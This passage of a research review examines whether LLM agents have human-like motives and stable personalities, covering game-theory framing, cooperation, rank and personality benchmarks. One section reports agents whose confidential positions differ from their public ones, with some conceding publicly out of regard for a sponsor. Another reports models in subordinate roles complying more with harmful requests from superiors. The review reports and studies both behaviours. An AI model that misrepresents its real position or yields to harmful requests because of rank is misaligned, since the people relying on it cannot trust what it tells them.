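Agents might also coordinate better if they tracked which partners they could rely on. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had agents rate their partners from 1 to 7 on eight traits after each round and give evidence for each rating. Four traits made up warmth (shared goals, collaboration, trustworthiness and maliciousness) and four made up competence (ability, reliability, adaptability and efficiency). The agents then used these profiles to plan. For example, an agent might check the work of a willing but careless partner or withhold trust from a skilled but malicious one.

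The researchers first tested the method with the small model Qwen3-8B in games against scripted partners. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best by cooperating, but each can take a smaller, safe payoff alone. The profiles cut the agent's shortfall from the best possible payoff from 65 to 15 per cent in this game, and from 135 to 78 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The improvement in the Prisoner's Dilemma may not reflect more cooperation, because in the ordinary version of the game an agent does best by defecting against a partner that never retaliates.

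They then tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on more complex tasks, where the baseline agents already had instructions for reasoning about the task. The benchmark scored coordination separately from the result. Here are some of the scores without and with profiles that each model wrote for itself.

| Task and model | Coordination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, a game of hidden enemies (Qwen) | 60.2 → 65.2 | 43.3 → 55.8 |
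| Programming under a central planner (GPT) | 52.2 → 73.0 | 45.8 → 50.7 |
| Programming as equals (Qwen) | 74.3 → 86.5 | 57.4 → 56.8 |
| Writing a research proposal (GPT) | 56.4 → 73.2 | 69.8 → 68.3 |
| Bargaining (GPT) | 77.5 → 70.1 | 57.2 → 57.0 |

The profiles helped most in Werewolf, where success depends largely on knowing whom to distrust. In the two rows before the last, the agents coordinated much better but did not produce better work. In bargaining, GPT's coordination score fell.

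The method depends on informative profiles. GPT-4o-mini tended to describe everyone in vague, positive terms, and both models generally gained more from Qwen's sharper judgements. The profiles can also lag behind a sudden change in a partner. Abdurahman and colleagues tested mainly these two small models, so the gains may differ for current models.

### Achievement or affiliation

When agents compromise with a partner instead of asking who is right, they look more like people high in affiliation than people high in achievement, who find compromise unappealing. Not testing the sepsis program also fits achievement badly, since an agent that never runs the finished program gets none of the feedback that people high in achievement want.

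The resemblance to affiliation is only partial. People high in affiliation excel at tasks that require cooperation, while many of these teams did worse than one well-informed agent. Schultheiss and Köllner describe a less flattering human parallel, linking strong affiliation in political leaders to surrounding themselves with like-minded people and developing a bunker mentality. But affiliative people care whose goodwill they are winning. If Pappu and colleagues are right about dilution, their agents treated an expert and a saboteur in much the same way. An agent can also keep to its assigned module or fail to read a message without having any social motive.

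None of these experiments measured the agents' motives or compared the same agents with and without a shared problem, so they can't show that joint problem solving makes agents more cooperative or brings out an achievement motive. A hidden-profile task could test the second claim. One group of agents would get a prompt about enjoying difficult problems and another a prompt about enjoying good company, and neither prompt would tell agents to share facts or defer. After each round, the researcher could privately tell an agent either how much its own answer had improved or how much its teammates liked working with it. Agents in the first group should respond to news of their own progress by looking for missing facts, even if this causes an argument, while those in the second should respond more to their teammates' approval.

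## What changes when only the social setting changes

A refund dispute and a hidden-profile puzzle differ in almost everything, including what the agents can gain. A cleaner test keeps the choices and payoffs the same and changes only the framing, such as the players' described relationship or their reason for meeting. If agents then cooperate more, a difference in the stated payoffs can't be the reason.

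In an experiment with people, American students and Israeli pilots played the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. Players cooperated more when it was called the Community Game. The name had a much larger effect than the people predicting the players' choices had expected, and players' reputations did not predict whether they would cooperate.

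Even this kind of test doesn't isolate a motive. A new description can change what an agent expects its partner to do as well as what the agent wants. If the word "friend" raised its estimate of the partner's cooperation from 60 to 80 per cent, Merrick and Shafi's achievement agent would pass its threshold of about 71 per cent and start cooperating, though its motive hadn't changed. The word may also suggest consequences that the payoffs leave out, such as having to face the friend next week. And a language model may just reproduce what people in stories about friends usually do.

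### Friends and chief executives

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma; the Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating always scores higher; and Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt, in which the better choice depends on what the partner does. Each game came in five settings: a summit of two heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, two industry leaders making a joint environmental commitment, two colleagues competing for a promotion, and two friends trying to reach a compromise. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and setting 300 times.

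On average, the setting mattered more than the game for GPT-3.5, while the game mattered more for the other two models. But all three cooperated most when the setting was an interaction between friends. The table compares the rates for friends and chief executives. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read these rates off the published charts.

| Game | GPT-3.5, executives → friends | GPT-4, executives → friends | LLaMa-2, executives → friends |
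|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

The average gain from friendship is 44 percentage points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give 0.307, or about 31 points, because they shrank every difference by 30 per cent to see whether their conclusion would survive. They ran no models themselves, so the smaller figure is a stress test of old results and no better as an estimate. Their confidence interval, 0.297 to 0.316, is too narrow for a general claim about friendship. It accounts for chance differences between runs but not for differences between descriptions, since all 7,200 choices come from one description of executives and one of friends.

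That one description of friends also mentions a purpose. Telling agents that they are friends "trying to reach a compromise" more or less tells them what to do, as does telling them that they are colleagues "competing for a promotion". To separate the effect of the relationship from that of the purpose, a researcher would need to test friends who compete and executives who seek a compromise.

GPT-4's explanations suggest another difficulty. The stated payoffs were the same in every setting, but GPT-4 also reasoned about payoffs that weren't stated. When it cooperated with a friend, it often put the long-term relationship ahead of the immediate payoff, although the game's description gave it no reason to expect future interactions. A person high in affiliation might well give the same explanation, but GPT-4 gave it when the prompt supplied a friend, and it never cooperated in the Prisoner's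 Dilemma between executives.

### Allies, enemies and imaginary worlds

*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) relies less on a single wording. Llama 3.3 wrote 100 short stories for each combination of topic, relationship and world. Topics included business, sport and global politics in three centuries. The two sides could be allies, neutral acquaintances or enemies, in the real world or an imaginary one. Each story was supposed to contain a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the outcomes described in words. Robinson and Burden told the models to ignore future consequences, which should discourage the kind of reasoning GPT-4 had used about friends.

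| Relationship | Llama 3.3 cooperated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated | GPT-4o cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 54% | 65% | 72% |
| Neutral | 49% | 53% | 61% |
| Enemies | 40% | about 47%, implied by its other averages | 44% |

Calling the other side an ally instead of an enemy raised cooperation by between 14 and 28 points. This is a large effect, though much smaller than GPT-4's jump from 0 to 99 per cent. It may be smaller partly because not all of these stories included an instruction to look for a compromise.

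Whether a story was set in the real world or an imaginary one made almost no difference on average. GPT-4o cooperated in 59 per cent of stories in both settings. But in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, its cooperation rate fell from 98 per cent in the real world to 37 per cent in an imaginary one, and the other two models showed a similar drop. The two sides were allies in both versions, so their relationship can't explain the drop.

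Robinson and Burden leave the cause open, but the stories themselves may be responsible. In one, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both choose strict conditions, they have "a moderate level of success", and if only the Fund does, the Bank enjoys a brief boost to its reputation. A model's choice could easily depend on the merits of lending policy and not on cooperation at all. When a writer describes payoffs only in words, the stakes can also change unintentionally from story to story. Using varied stories makes the result less dependent on one sentence, but it also makes it less certain that only the social setting has changed.

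Many individual choices were also unstable. Each model saw every story twice, with the labels A and B swapped. The swap reversed the decision in 15 per cent of cases for Llama and Claude and 21 per cent for GPT-4o.

### Stories with and without numbers

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked their stories more closely in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They wrote 1,535 scenarios about serious risks, each based on one of six games, with a numerical payoff for every outcome. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The payoffs were in the right order for the intended game in all but five scenarios. Two people sorted 30 of the stories by game without seeing the payoffs, and they agreed with each other on 26.

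The team first gave 15 models the story alone, with each model playing against a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, both copies cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average, but the rate was 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. These models read the same descriptions of relationships, so the setting alone doesn't determine what an agent does.

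When the researchers then added the numerical payoffs to the story, equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points across 14 models, and choices with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved the other way. When they removed the story and showed only the payoffs, models defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma about 91 per cent of the time.

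Adding the numbers didn't change the relationship, but it made the prompt look more like a game theory exercise. Cobben and colleagues think this brought out more self-interested reasoning. Their analysis of four models' written reasoning offers some support, since maximising one's own payoff was a more common theme when the outcome was bad for the group. But a student who defects in an economics exam may be giving the answer the examiner wants rather than being selfish. In McClelland's terms, the same choice to defect could be a bid for advantage over the other side, which fits power, or an attempt to solve the problem correctly, which fits achievement.

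### When agents can talk first

The agents in these experiments chose without speaking to each other. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let agents exchange one sentence before each round. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and they aren't binding. Four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) played four ten-round games in six settings: neutral, business, environmental, social, team and international relations. One hundred pairs played in each condition, with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 games.

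The main measure was how often an agent changed its choice from one round to the next. An agent that chose at random, cooperating with probability p, would switch at this rate:

switching rate = 2p(1 − p)

The rate peaks at 50 per cent, when p is one half. Without messages, the models switched 63.8 per cent of the time, so they must have been alternating to some extent. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its choice after every round in 91.5 per cent of its runs. It did this even in Harmony, another name for the Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating always gives the higher payoff. An agent that alternates like this isn't consistently pursuing friendship, influence or a high score.

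With messages, switching fell to 18.9 per cent, and cooperation rose by roughly 18 to 23 points, depending on the game. Messages made play steadier in 54 of the 64 combinations of model and game with a neutral, business, environmental or international setting, but in only 17 of the 32 with a social or team setting. They made play less steady in five combinations, all social or team. Play in those settings may already have been fairly steady, which would leave less room for improvement but wouldn't explain why five combinations got worse.

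Some of the steadying effect had little to do with what the partner said. When the team replayed Qwen's decisions, the partner's latest message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and irrelevant text lowered it by 7.4. The same text raised switching by 8.2 points when it appeared as the partner's message. So both the content and the apparent speaker mattered, at least for Qwen.

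Communication does not always help, either. When Cobben and colleagues added messages to their Chicken scenarios, crashes rose from 6 to 26 per cent, and models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on.

### Rewording without a social meaning

If an irrelevant text can steady an agent's play, a sentence about friends may also affect it for reasons unrelated to friendship. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) shows how large such effects can be. Seven models each made a single decision as one of four players. In one game, players took 0 to 30 tokens from a shared resource that became less productive as they took more. In the other, they contributed 0 to 30 tokens to a fund that paid out only if the total reached 60.

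The researchers filled in a number beforehand and measured its pull:

pull = probability of that number when filled in − probability of that number otherwise

If a model chose 18 with a probability of 0.1 by itself and 0.7 when 18 was already on the form, the pull would be 0.6. In the resource game, the average pull was positive for all six numbers tested. One of them was 26, which is more than is best for the group and more than an ideally self-interested player would take.

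How strongly the number influenced the models depended on the sentence that introduced it. Telling models to "select whatever number you prefer" weakened its influence in both games. Saying that the system suggested the number strengthened its influence only in the resource game. The same model could follow the suggestion under one wording and nearly ignore it under another.

None of these sentences described a relationship or a social purpose, but they changed how much agents took from a common resource or gave to a common fund. A framing experiment therefore needs neutral rewordings for comparison. Otherwise, a researcher who changes one sentence and sees cooperation rise by ten points can't tell whether the reference to friendship caused the increase or whether almost any new sentence might have caused it.

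People also follow defaults. In an earlier experiment with a shared resource, a default changed how much people took at first, but the effect faded over later rounds once the default was gone. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite research in which models responded to such nudges much more strongly than people do. They also cite an experiment with framed Prisoner's Dilemmas, where the framing had strong effects on models that broadly resembled its effects on people. So a model may respond in the same direction as a person but to a different degree.

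### Rank is not a power motive

Saying that "the system suggests" a number gives the number a hint of authority. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) made authority explicit by giving agents unequal jobs, such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, or bishop and priest. They looked for four effects of rank that psychologists have found in people. They tested six models: two versions of Llama, one each of Qwen and Phi, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

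| Effect of rank in people | Result for the models |
|---|---|
| Superiors say "we" more and "I" less | Clear in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, slight in both Llama models, absent in Qwen and Phi |
| Subordinates adapt their style more to their partner's | No significant difference between ranks |
| Superiors are more persuasive | Success 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points higher in all six |
| Subordinates comply with a superior's harmful requests | Compliance 2.0 to 3.7 points higher in all six |

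With GPT-4.1, for instance, "we" and similar words made up 3.7 per cent of a superior's words and 2.9 per cent of a subordinate's. The differences in persuasion and compliance were small but went in the same direction for every model. Both measures rely on GPT-5 as a judge, and its judgements matched people's in 83 and 80 per cent of the cases people checked.

Rank gives someone authority, which is different from the power motive. A principal can overrule a teacher whether or not the principal enjoys it, and a teacher who loves winning people over has the motive without the rank. The refund dispute, which Han and colleagues labelled a power task, gives neither side authority over the other.

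The persuasion result is mainly about position. The senior and junior persuaders began from the same kind of material, the first two turns of existing conversations, but differed in rank, so at least some of the seniors' advantage probably came from how the junior agents treated a superior. We therefore learn about the listener's deference but little about whether the speaker wanted influence. The pronouns are also ambiguous, because frequent use of "we" could suggest affiliation but was a mark of leaders in the human research.

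A researcher could separate position from motive by giving some principals and some teachers a prompt about enjoying influence, and the others a prompt about enjoying good company. If principals persuaded equally well with either prompt, rank would be enough to explain their success. If teachers who enjoyed influence kept arguing after a refusal and those who enjoyed company stopped, the stated motive would have had an effect separate from rank.

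### What agents say in confidence

People often disagree with a superior in private but go along in public. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes et al., 2026) tested whether agents do the same. Two copies of a model debated whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. In each of five rounds, the researchers asked each agent for a confidential statement that its partner would never see, and then for a public one. They did not tell the agents to agree, persuade or win.

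The team also varied what the agents knew about their relationship. In some debates the first agent had a reason to side with the second, such as a past favour from a sponsor or a grant application that depended on the partner's goodwill. The first agent's public and confidential positions differed 39.9 per cent of the time in these debates, compared with 2.8 per cent when the prompt added no information about the relationship. When the added information supported the first agent's original position, the two differed only 0.5 per cent of the time. Neither a longer prompt nor the promise of confidentiality was therefore enough to produce the higher rate.

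| Model | Positions differed: shared past | Positions differed: future consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3% | 9.3% |

The average over all ten models was about 46 per cent with a shared past and 34 per cent with future consequences. An agent that cared only about its career would presumably respond more to future consequences, so the figures suggest something more like loyalty or a sense of debt. This evidence is weak, because a past sponsor may still have influence and the descriptions differed in other ways.

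In the promotion debate, one agent said in confidence that it had sided with the committee partly out of regard for its sponsor's influence, while the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient. Affiliation could explain this concession, but the partner's goodwill also brought funding or protected a career, so someone who wanted those benefits and didn't care about the friendship would make the same concession. To tell the two motives apart, the researchers could remove every professional consequence and leave only a friend who would be hurt by disagreement.

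This experiment changed the stakes as well as the relationship, so comparing its debates with one another can't isolate the effect of the relationship. The comparison between public and confidential statements is cleaner, because only the audience differs. But Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn against treating the confidential statement as what the model really believes. It is a second piece of text, written for a different reader. Most models in Mansuri and colleagues' follow-up did not show this split between public and confidential statements.

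### One task with three stated motives

No study appears to have given agents McClelland's three motives, one at a time, in a single task. A researcher could do this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents see the payoffs and talk briefly before each choice. One prompt would describe an agent that enjoys doing difficult things well (achievement), another an agent that enjoys being on good terms with people (affiliation), and a third an agent that enjoys having an effect on others (power). The prompts would avoid words such as "cooperative" or "competitive", which tell the agent how to play. Each prompt would need several wordings, and a control prompt could mention something irrelevant, such as enjoying hot weather.

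Every agent would play once with a fellow executive and once with a friend, and would first estimate how likely its partner was to cooperate. If agents cooperated 20 per cent of the time as executives and 80 per cent as friends, whatever their stated motive, the setting alone would explain the difference. The stated motive would explain it if agents motivated by good relations cooperated 70 per cent of the time in both settings and those motivated by influence 30 per cent. Atkinson's theory, which multiplies motive by incentive, suggests a third pattern, in which the wish for good relations matters much more with a friend because there is a friendship to preserve. The agents' estimates would show whether the prompt had changed what they expected their partners to do instead of what they themselves wanted.

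Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, came fairly close to changing only the social setting. They prompted GPT-3.5 to be cooperative, competitive, altruistic or self-interested and had it play two games with otherwise similar instructions. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the result. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers also varied how the partner behaved. The model's behaviour matched the descriptions to some extent, more so in the Dictator Game, and cooperative agents showed some sign of returning their partner's cooperation. But "cooperative" and "competitive" already describe the behaviour the researchers measured. The competitive prompt covers one aspect of power, the altruistic one is closer to care than to affiliation, and none corresponds to achievement.

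Phelps and Russell summarise two earlier experiments in which the researchers told agents more directly what to want. Fulin Guo told GPT-3.5 agents to consider profit and strategy, and those also told to consider social preferences cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. John Horton told agents to care only about fairness, only about the two players' total payoff, or only about their own payoff. In one choice, based on an experiment with people, an agent could keep 600 units and give 300, or keep 500 and give 700.

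| What the agent cares about | Keep 600, give 300 | Keep 500, give 700 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 600 | 500 | Keep 600 |
| Total payoff | 900 | 1,200 | Keep 500 |
| Fairness (gap between players) | 300 | 200 | Keep 500 |

This choice separates selfish agents from the others but can't distinguish a wish for fairness from a wish for the largest total, so Horton needed several such choices. The prompts had the expected effects in the newer versions of GPT-3 that he tested but made no difference in older ones.

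## Whether the agent has a motive or the task supplies it

Horton's agents divided points fairly because a prompt told them to care about fairness. An agent with its own motive would favour fairness without the prompt, and would still do so when the task changed. Most of the shifts described so far, such as holding out for a refund but conceding over artworks, could happen whether or not the agent had a motive of its own.

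### Three readings of a shift

Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the shifts between their four conversations as adaptation. A warm person who thinks a shop has cheated them becomes colder, but probably stays warmer than a cold person would in the same dispute. If agents work like this, their behaviour depends on both a stable disposition and the situation, which would explain why agreeable agents conceded more in both negotiations.

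Agents might instead be inconsistent, as some were when researchers only swapped two answer labels. A difference in results between two tasks could then be due to chance in a few conversations.

The third possibility is that the agent has no disposition and its behaviour follows from the text it is given, including the personality prompt, the task and the partner's messages. People often write angrily about refund disputes, so a model trained on their writing does too. This explains why agents' shifts resemble people's without assuming anything beyond how language models work. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, make a related argument about simulated people. A written profile stays the same in every situation, so the model invents any change in behaviour, and that change would suit anyone with the same profile. For example, a real resident may ignore a flood warning from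 the city but leave when a neighbour knocks, and the profile "distrusts authorities" doesn't specify that difference.

| | Adapted disposition | Inconsistency | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task again | The same shift | A different shift | The same shift |
| The same task in other words | Much the same shift | A different shift | Possibly a different shift |
| Rank order of agents from task to task | Mostly kept | Lost | Kept as long as their prompts differ |
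| Models without personality prompts | Lasting differences | No lasting differences | Few differences |

If an agent's behaviour shifts in the same way whenever a task is repeated, that is evidence against inconsistency, but either a disposition or the task's text alone could produce the shift. The agents' rank order across tasks is more informative, provided they have no personality prompts. A personality prompt repeated in every task is part of the text and can keep the order stable by itself.

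### Whole Trait Theory

Psychologists had a similar argument about people, because a person's behaviour in one situation predicts their behaviour in another rather poorly. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, answer that a trait has two parts. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's states, such as how extraverted or agreeable they are at a given moment. The explanatory part is the mental processes that produce those states, such as the person's goals and how they interpret the situation.

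Suppose observers rate two invented people for warmth from 1 to 7.

| | Small talk | Refund dispute | Ranking task | Comforting a friend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Ada is one point warmer than Ben in every task, but she is colder in the dispute than he is in small talk, so anyone who saw only those two conversations would think Ben was the warmer of the two. The variance within each person is 2.5 and the variance between their averages is 0.25, so 91 per cent of the variation is within people, despite the constant difference between them. Ada's goal explains her low score in the dispute, where she wants her money more than she wants company.

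Evidence from daily life is consistent with this. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions*, Fleeson followed people for two to three weeks and found that a typical person showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait, yet people's average levels were almost perfectly stable. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* gives a correlation of 0.21 between one report of extraverted behaviour and the trait. The trait therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in single reports, so a single moment reveals little about a person's average.

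To apply the theory to agents, we can write an agent's behaviour in a task as a sum:

behaviour = agent's usual level + effect of the task + agent's own response to that task + noise

If the same shift recurs when a task is repeated, noise is small compared with the task's effects. If agents keep their rank order across tasks, their usual levels differ, and their individual responses to particular tasks don't cancel out that difference. A third person, Cleo, might be cold in small talk and warm in disputes every week. She would break the rank order but still have a stable if–then pattern, like those psychologists found in picture stories. So the apparent reversals in how neuroticism and extraversion affected agreement would count as part of a disposition only if they recurred when the tasks were repeated.

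How many tasks would a researcher need? Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, scored three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people on 26 scales, including Big Five traits and the values power and achievement. About 26 per cent of the variation was between people and 74 per cent within them. If r is the share between people, the reliability of an average over k situations is:

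reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.26, reliability is 0.26 for one situation, 0.58 for four and 0.78 for ten. If agents varied as much as these writers, the four conversations of 2026 would rank them only roughly. However, the 74 per cent includes measurement error, which was probably large. Harry and colleagues scored every post by two methods, and the two methods' scores on the same scale correlated at only 0.06 on average.

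### Whether the same shift comes back

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four models and two agent systems a standard Big Five questionnaire, which scores each trait out of 60. They then repeated the questionnaire after telling the models they were in one of six places, such as a bar or at work, or going through one of six life events, such as getting married or losing a job.

Some scores changed a lot. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped more than 12 points on both conscientiousness and agreeableness. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper describes shifts of up to 10 points between places in its text, but its table of average effects lists only values below 0.1.

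The team also repeated each test. The table shows the intraclass correlation for a single test, where 1 means that repeats give identical results.

| System | No situation | With a situation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| AutoGen (an agent system running on GPT-4o-mini) | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| CAMEL (an agent system running on GPT-4o-mini) | 0.75 | 0.65 |
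| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Repeats agreed fairly well even when the prompt included a situation, which counts against pure inconsistency. But the researchers automatically reran trials whose repeats differed too much, so the measured agreement is probably too high. They also used a low temperature setting, which makes a model's answers less varied.

The prompt for the second test makes the shifts hard to interpret. It included the model's earlier scores and some earlier answers, instructed it to immerse itself in the situation, and stated that the place and event "might subtly influence" its reactions. A model that reports more anxiety after a divorce scenario may be giving the answer it inferred the researchers expected. The questionnaire also measures only what a model says about itself, and the study did not observe its behaviour, such as whether it made small talk in the bar.

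Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, looked inside two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, for a pattern that recurs when the situation does. They asked the models questions on 30 topics under opposite personality prompts, such as extraverted and introverted, and recorded how often each neuron, a small unit of the network, was active. They counted a neuron as a persona neuron for a topic if the two rates differed by more than 10 percentage points, for example if it was active for 40 per cent of the words under the extraverted prompt and 25 per cent under the introverted one.

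The sets of neurons differed from topic to topic. On a map of the activation patterns, topics within one trait were up to about as far apart as the traits were from each other. Similar topics lay close together, and different questions on one topic produced similar patterns.

These situation-specific patterns have some practical use, as Wei and colleagues used them to control a model's personality. For a new question, their method finds the most similar topics and strengthens the neurons that belong to them. A judge rated its answers 9.59 out of 10 on average for showing the intended trait, compared with 9.43 for a method that ignores the topic, and its scores also varied less, with a variance of 0.30 compared with 0.49.

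This supports the idea that similar situations produce a similar internal response, but that response may not come from a disposition. The team found the neurons by comparing two prompts, so these neurons show how a model carries out an instruction about personality. Topics also differ in vocabulary, so a question about medicine would activate different neurons from one about sport even in a model with no personality. Finally, the topic clusters come partly from a technique that looks for the directions that best separate labelled groups.

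### Whether agents keep their rank order

PTCBENCH contains a small test of rank order. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be high or low on a trait, then gave it a divorce scenario. If the reported shifts are in the same units as the scores, the results for two traits were as follows.

| Trait | High prompt, before → after | Low prompt, before → after | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 52.5 → 49.2 | 20.9 → 21.5 | 31.7 → 27.7 |
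| Neuroticism | 55.1 → 52.5 | 13.5 → 19.7 | 41.6 → 32.8 |

The scores clearly kept their order in the second test. But that test repeated the personality description, so the text alone would produce the same result. The gap between the scores may also have narrowed because scores near the top or bottom of a scale have more room to move towards the middle.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) comes closer to the test we need because it compares models without personality prompts. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics, as news articles, Reddit posts, school essays, video scripts or texts with no set audience. Classifiers scored the texts for the Big Five personality traits and six emotions, and the team ranked the models within each format.

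They measured agreement between the five rankings by Kendall's W, where 1 means that every format gives the same order. With five rankings, random orders would average 0.2, and W converts to an average correlation between pairs of rankings:

average correlation = (5W − 1) ÷ 4

| Trait | Kendall's W | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Agreeableness | 0.75 | 0.69 |
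| Neuroticism | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Openness | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Extraversion | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The models ranked in largely the same order across formats. For agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth, differences between models accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in average scores and the format for only 5 per cent. Another 29 per cent came from models responding differently to particular formats. This is the best available evidence that a model brings a tendency of its own to a task.

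The tendency is very weak, though. Agreeableness scores for all nine models in all five formats lay within 0.7 percentage points of one another, and extraversion scores within 0.3. A ranking can be quite stable even when the differences are too small for a reader to notice. The models also wrote without a partner who could provoke or charm them.

In another part of the study, the team asked five models to choose between countries, for instance which has "better vibes", while writing in one of the formats. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the format detectably changed the choices in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question and 5 per cent for changing the temperature. All five models chose countries of the Global South more often when writing a video script, which a shared response to the text would explain but random inconsistency would not.

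Harry and Feng compared agents given personality prompts with people who write in several communities. Agents with fixed profiles behaved almost the same in every situation and varied much less than people did. Letting the situation select a role, such as parent or employee, brought the amount of variation closer to people's on all five traits. But no system they tested reproduced more than a little of how particular people respond to particular situations. These agents changed too little, which fits the nearly constant word counts in the four conversations of 2026 and makes it harder to argue that agents adapt, at least in what they write.

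### Motives a model might bring with it

Personality scores don't show what an agent wants. The obvious way to look for implicit motives would be the Picture Story Exercise. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026) used the older test on which that exercise is modelled. Fifteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 63 stories about seven of Murray's pictures.

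They didn't score the stories for achievement, affiliation or power, however. Other models rated them on eight scales of psychological maturity, such as how complex the characters are, how deeply they invest in relationships and how they handle aggression. The stories showed a good understanding of relationships but scored consistently low on aggression. Larger and newer models generally scored higher, which suggests that the scales partly measure skill at writing about people. Dzega and colleagues say the models may also have recognised a psychological test and avoided hostile content. If so, they would also have left out some of the more forceful power imagery. Someone could still run the motive classifiers on these stories and check whether the models rank in the same order from picture to picture.

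In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) measured motivation explicitly, by asking models about it directly. Before each task, five models rated how motivated they were to do it, from 0 to 100. The models rated coding tasks high and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, low. When the researchers asked again about the same tasks, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88.

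The ratings predicted some behaviour. In separate sessions, models had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out, and they more often chose the one they had rated higher. If the published coefficient is the change in log-odds per point, a task rated 50 points above its alternative would have about a 69 per cent chance of being chosen by the model whose ratings least predicted its choices, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Ratings also correlated at 0.33 with how well the models did the task, or 0.41 when they gave the rating afterwards, which correspond to 11 and 17 per cent of the variation in performance.

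Promising a model a reward of $1,000 raised its ratings but didn't reliably improve its work. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered its rating, its effort and the quality of its answer. But that instruction also included the words "no point in trying hard", so a model that did worse was following the instruction.

The type of task explained 68 per cent of the variation in ratings. Nahum and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign that the reports are meaningful, but it also means that the ratings mostly reflect the tasks. A model may have learned that people find programming interesting and endless counting dull. It can also program but cannot count endlessly, which would connect its ratings, choices and performance even if it had no wish to do well. A researcher could test for an achievement motive by varying the difficulty of tasks of the same type and checking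 whether a model prefers those it completes about half the time, as Atkinson's formula predicts.

### Values with and without a prompt

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works the same way when it expresses a value on its own as when it is instructed to. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include power and achievement but not affiliation. The nearest value to affiliation is benevolence.

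The researchers collected the model's answers to more than 26,000 real user questions, once with no value in the prompt and once with an instruction such as "You value Stimulation." Another model marked which answers expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers averaged the first model's activations over the answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average over those that didn't. This gave one vector per condition, a list of numbers that represents a direction inside the model. Adding the vector to the activations made the model express the value more strongly.

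To find what belongs only to the unprompted vector, v, they removed the part of it that points the same way as the prompted vector, w:

remainder = v − (v·w ÷ w·w) × w

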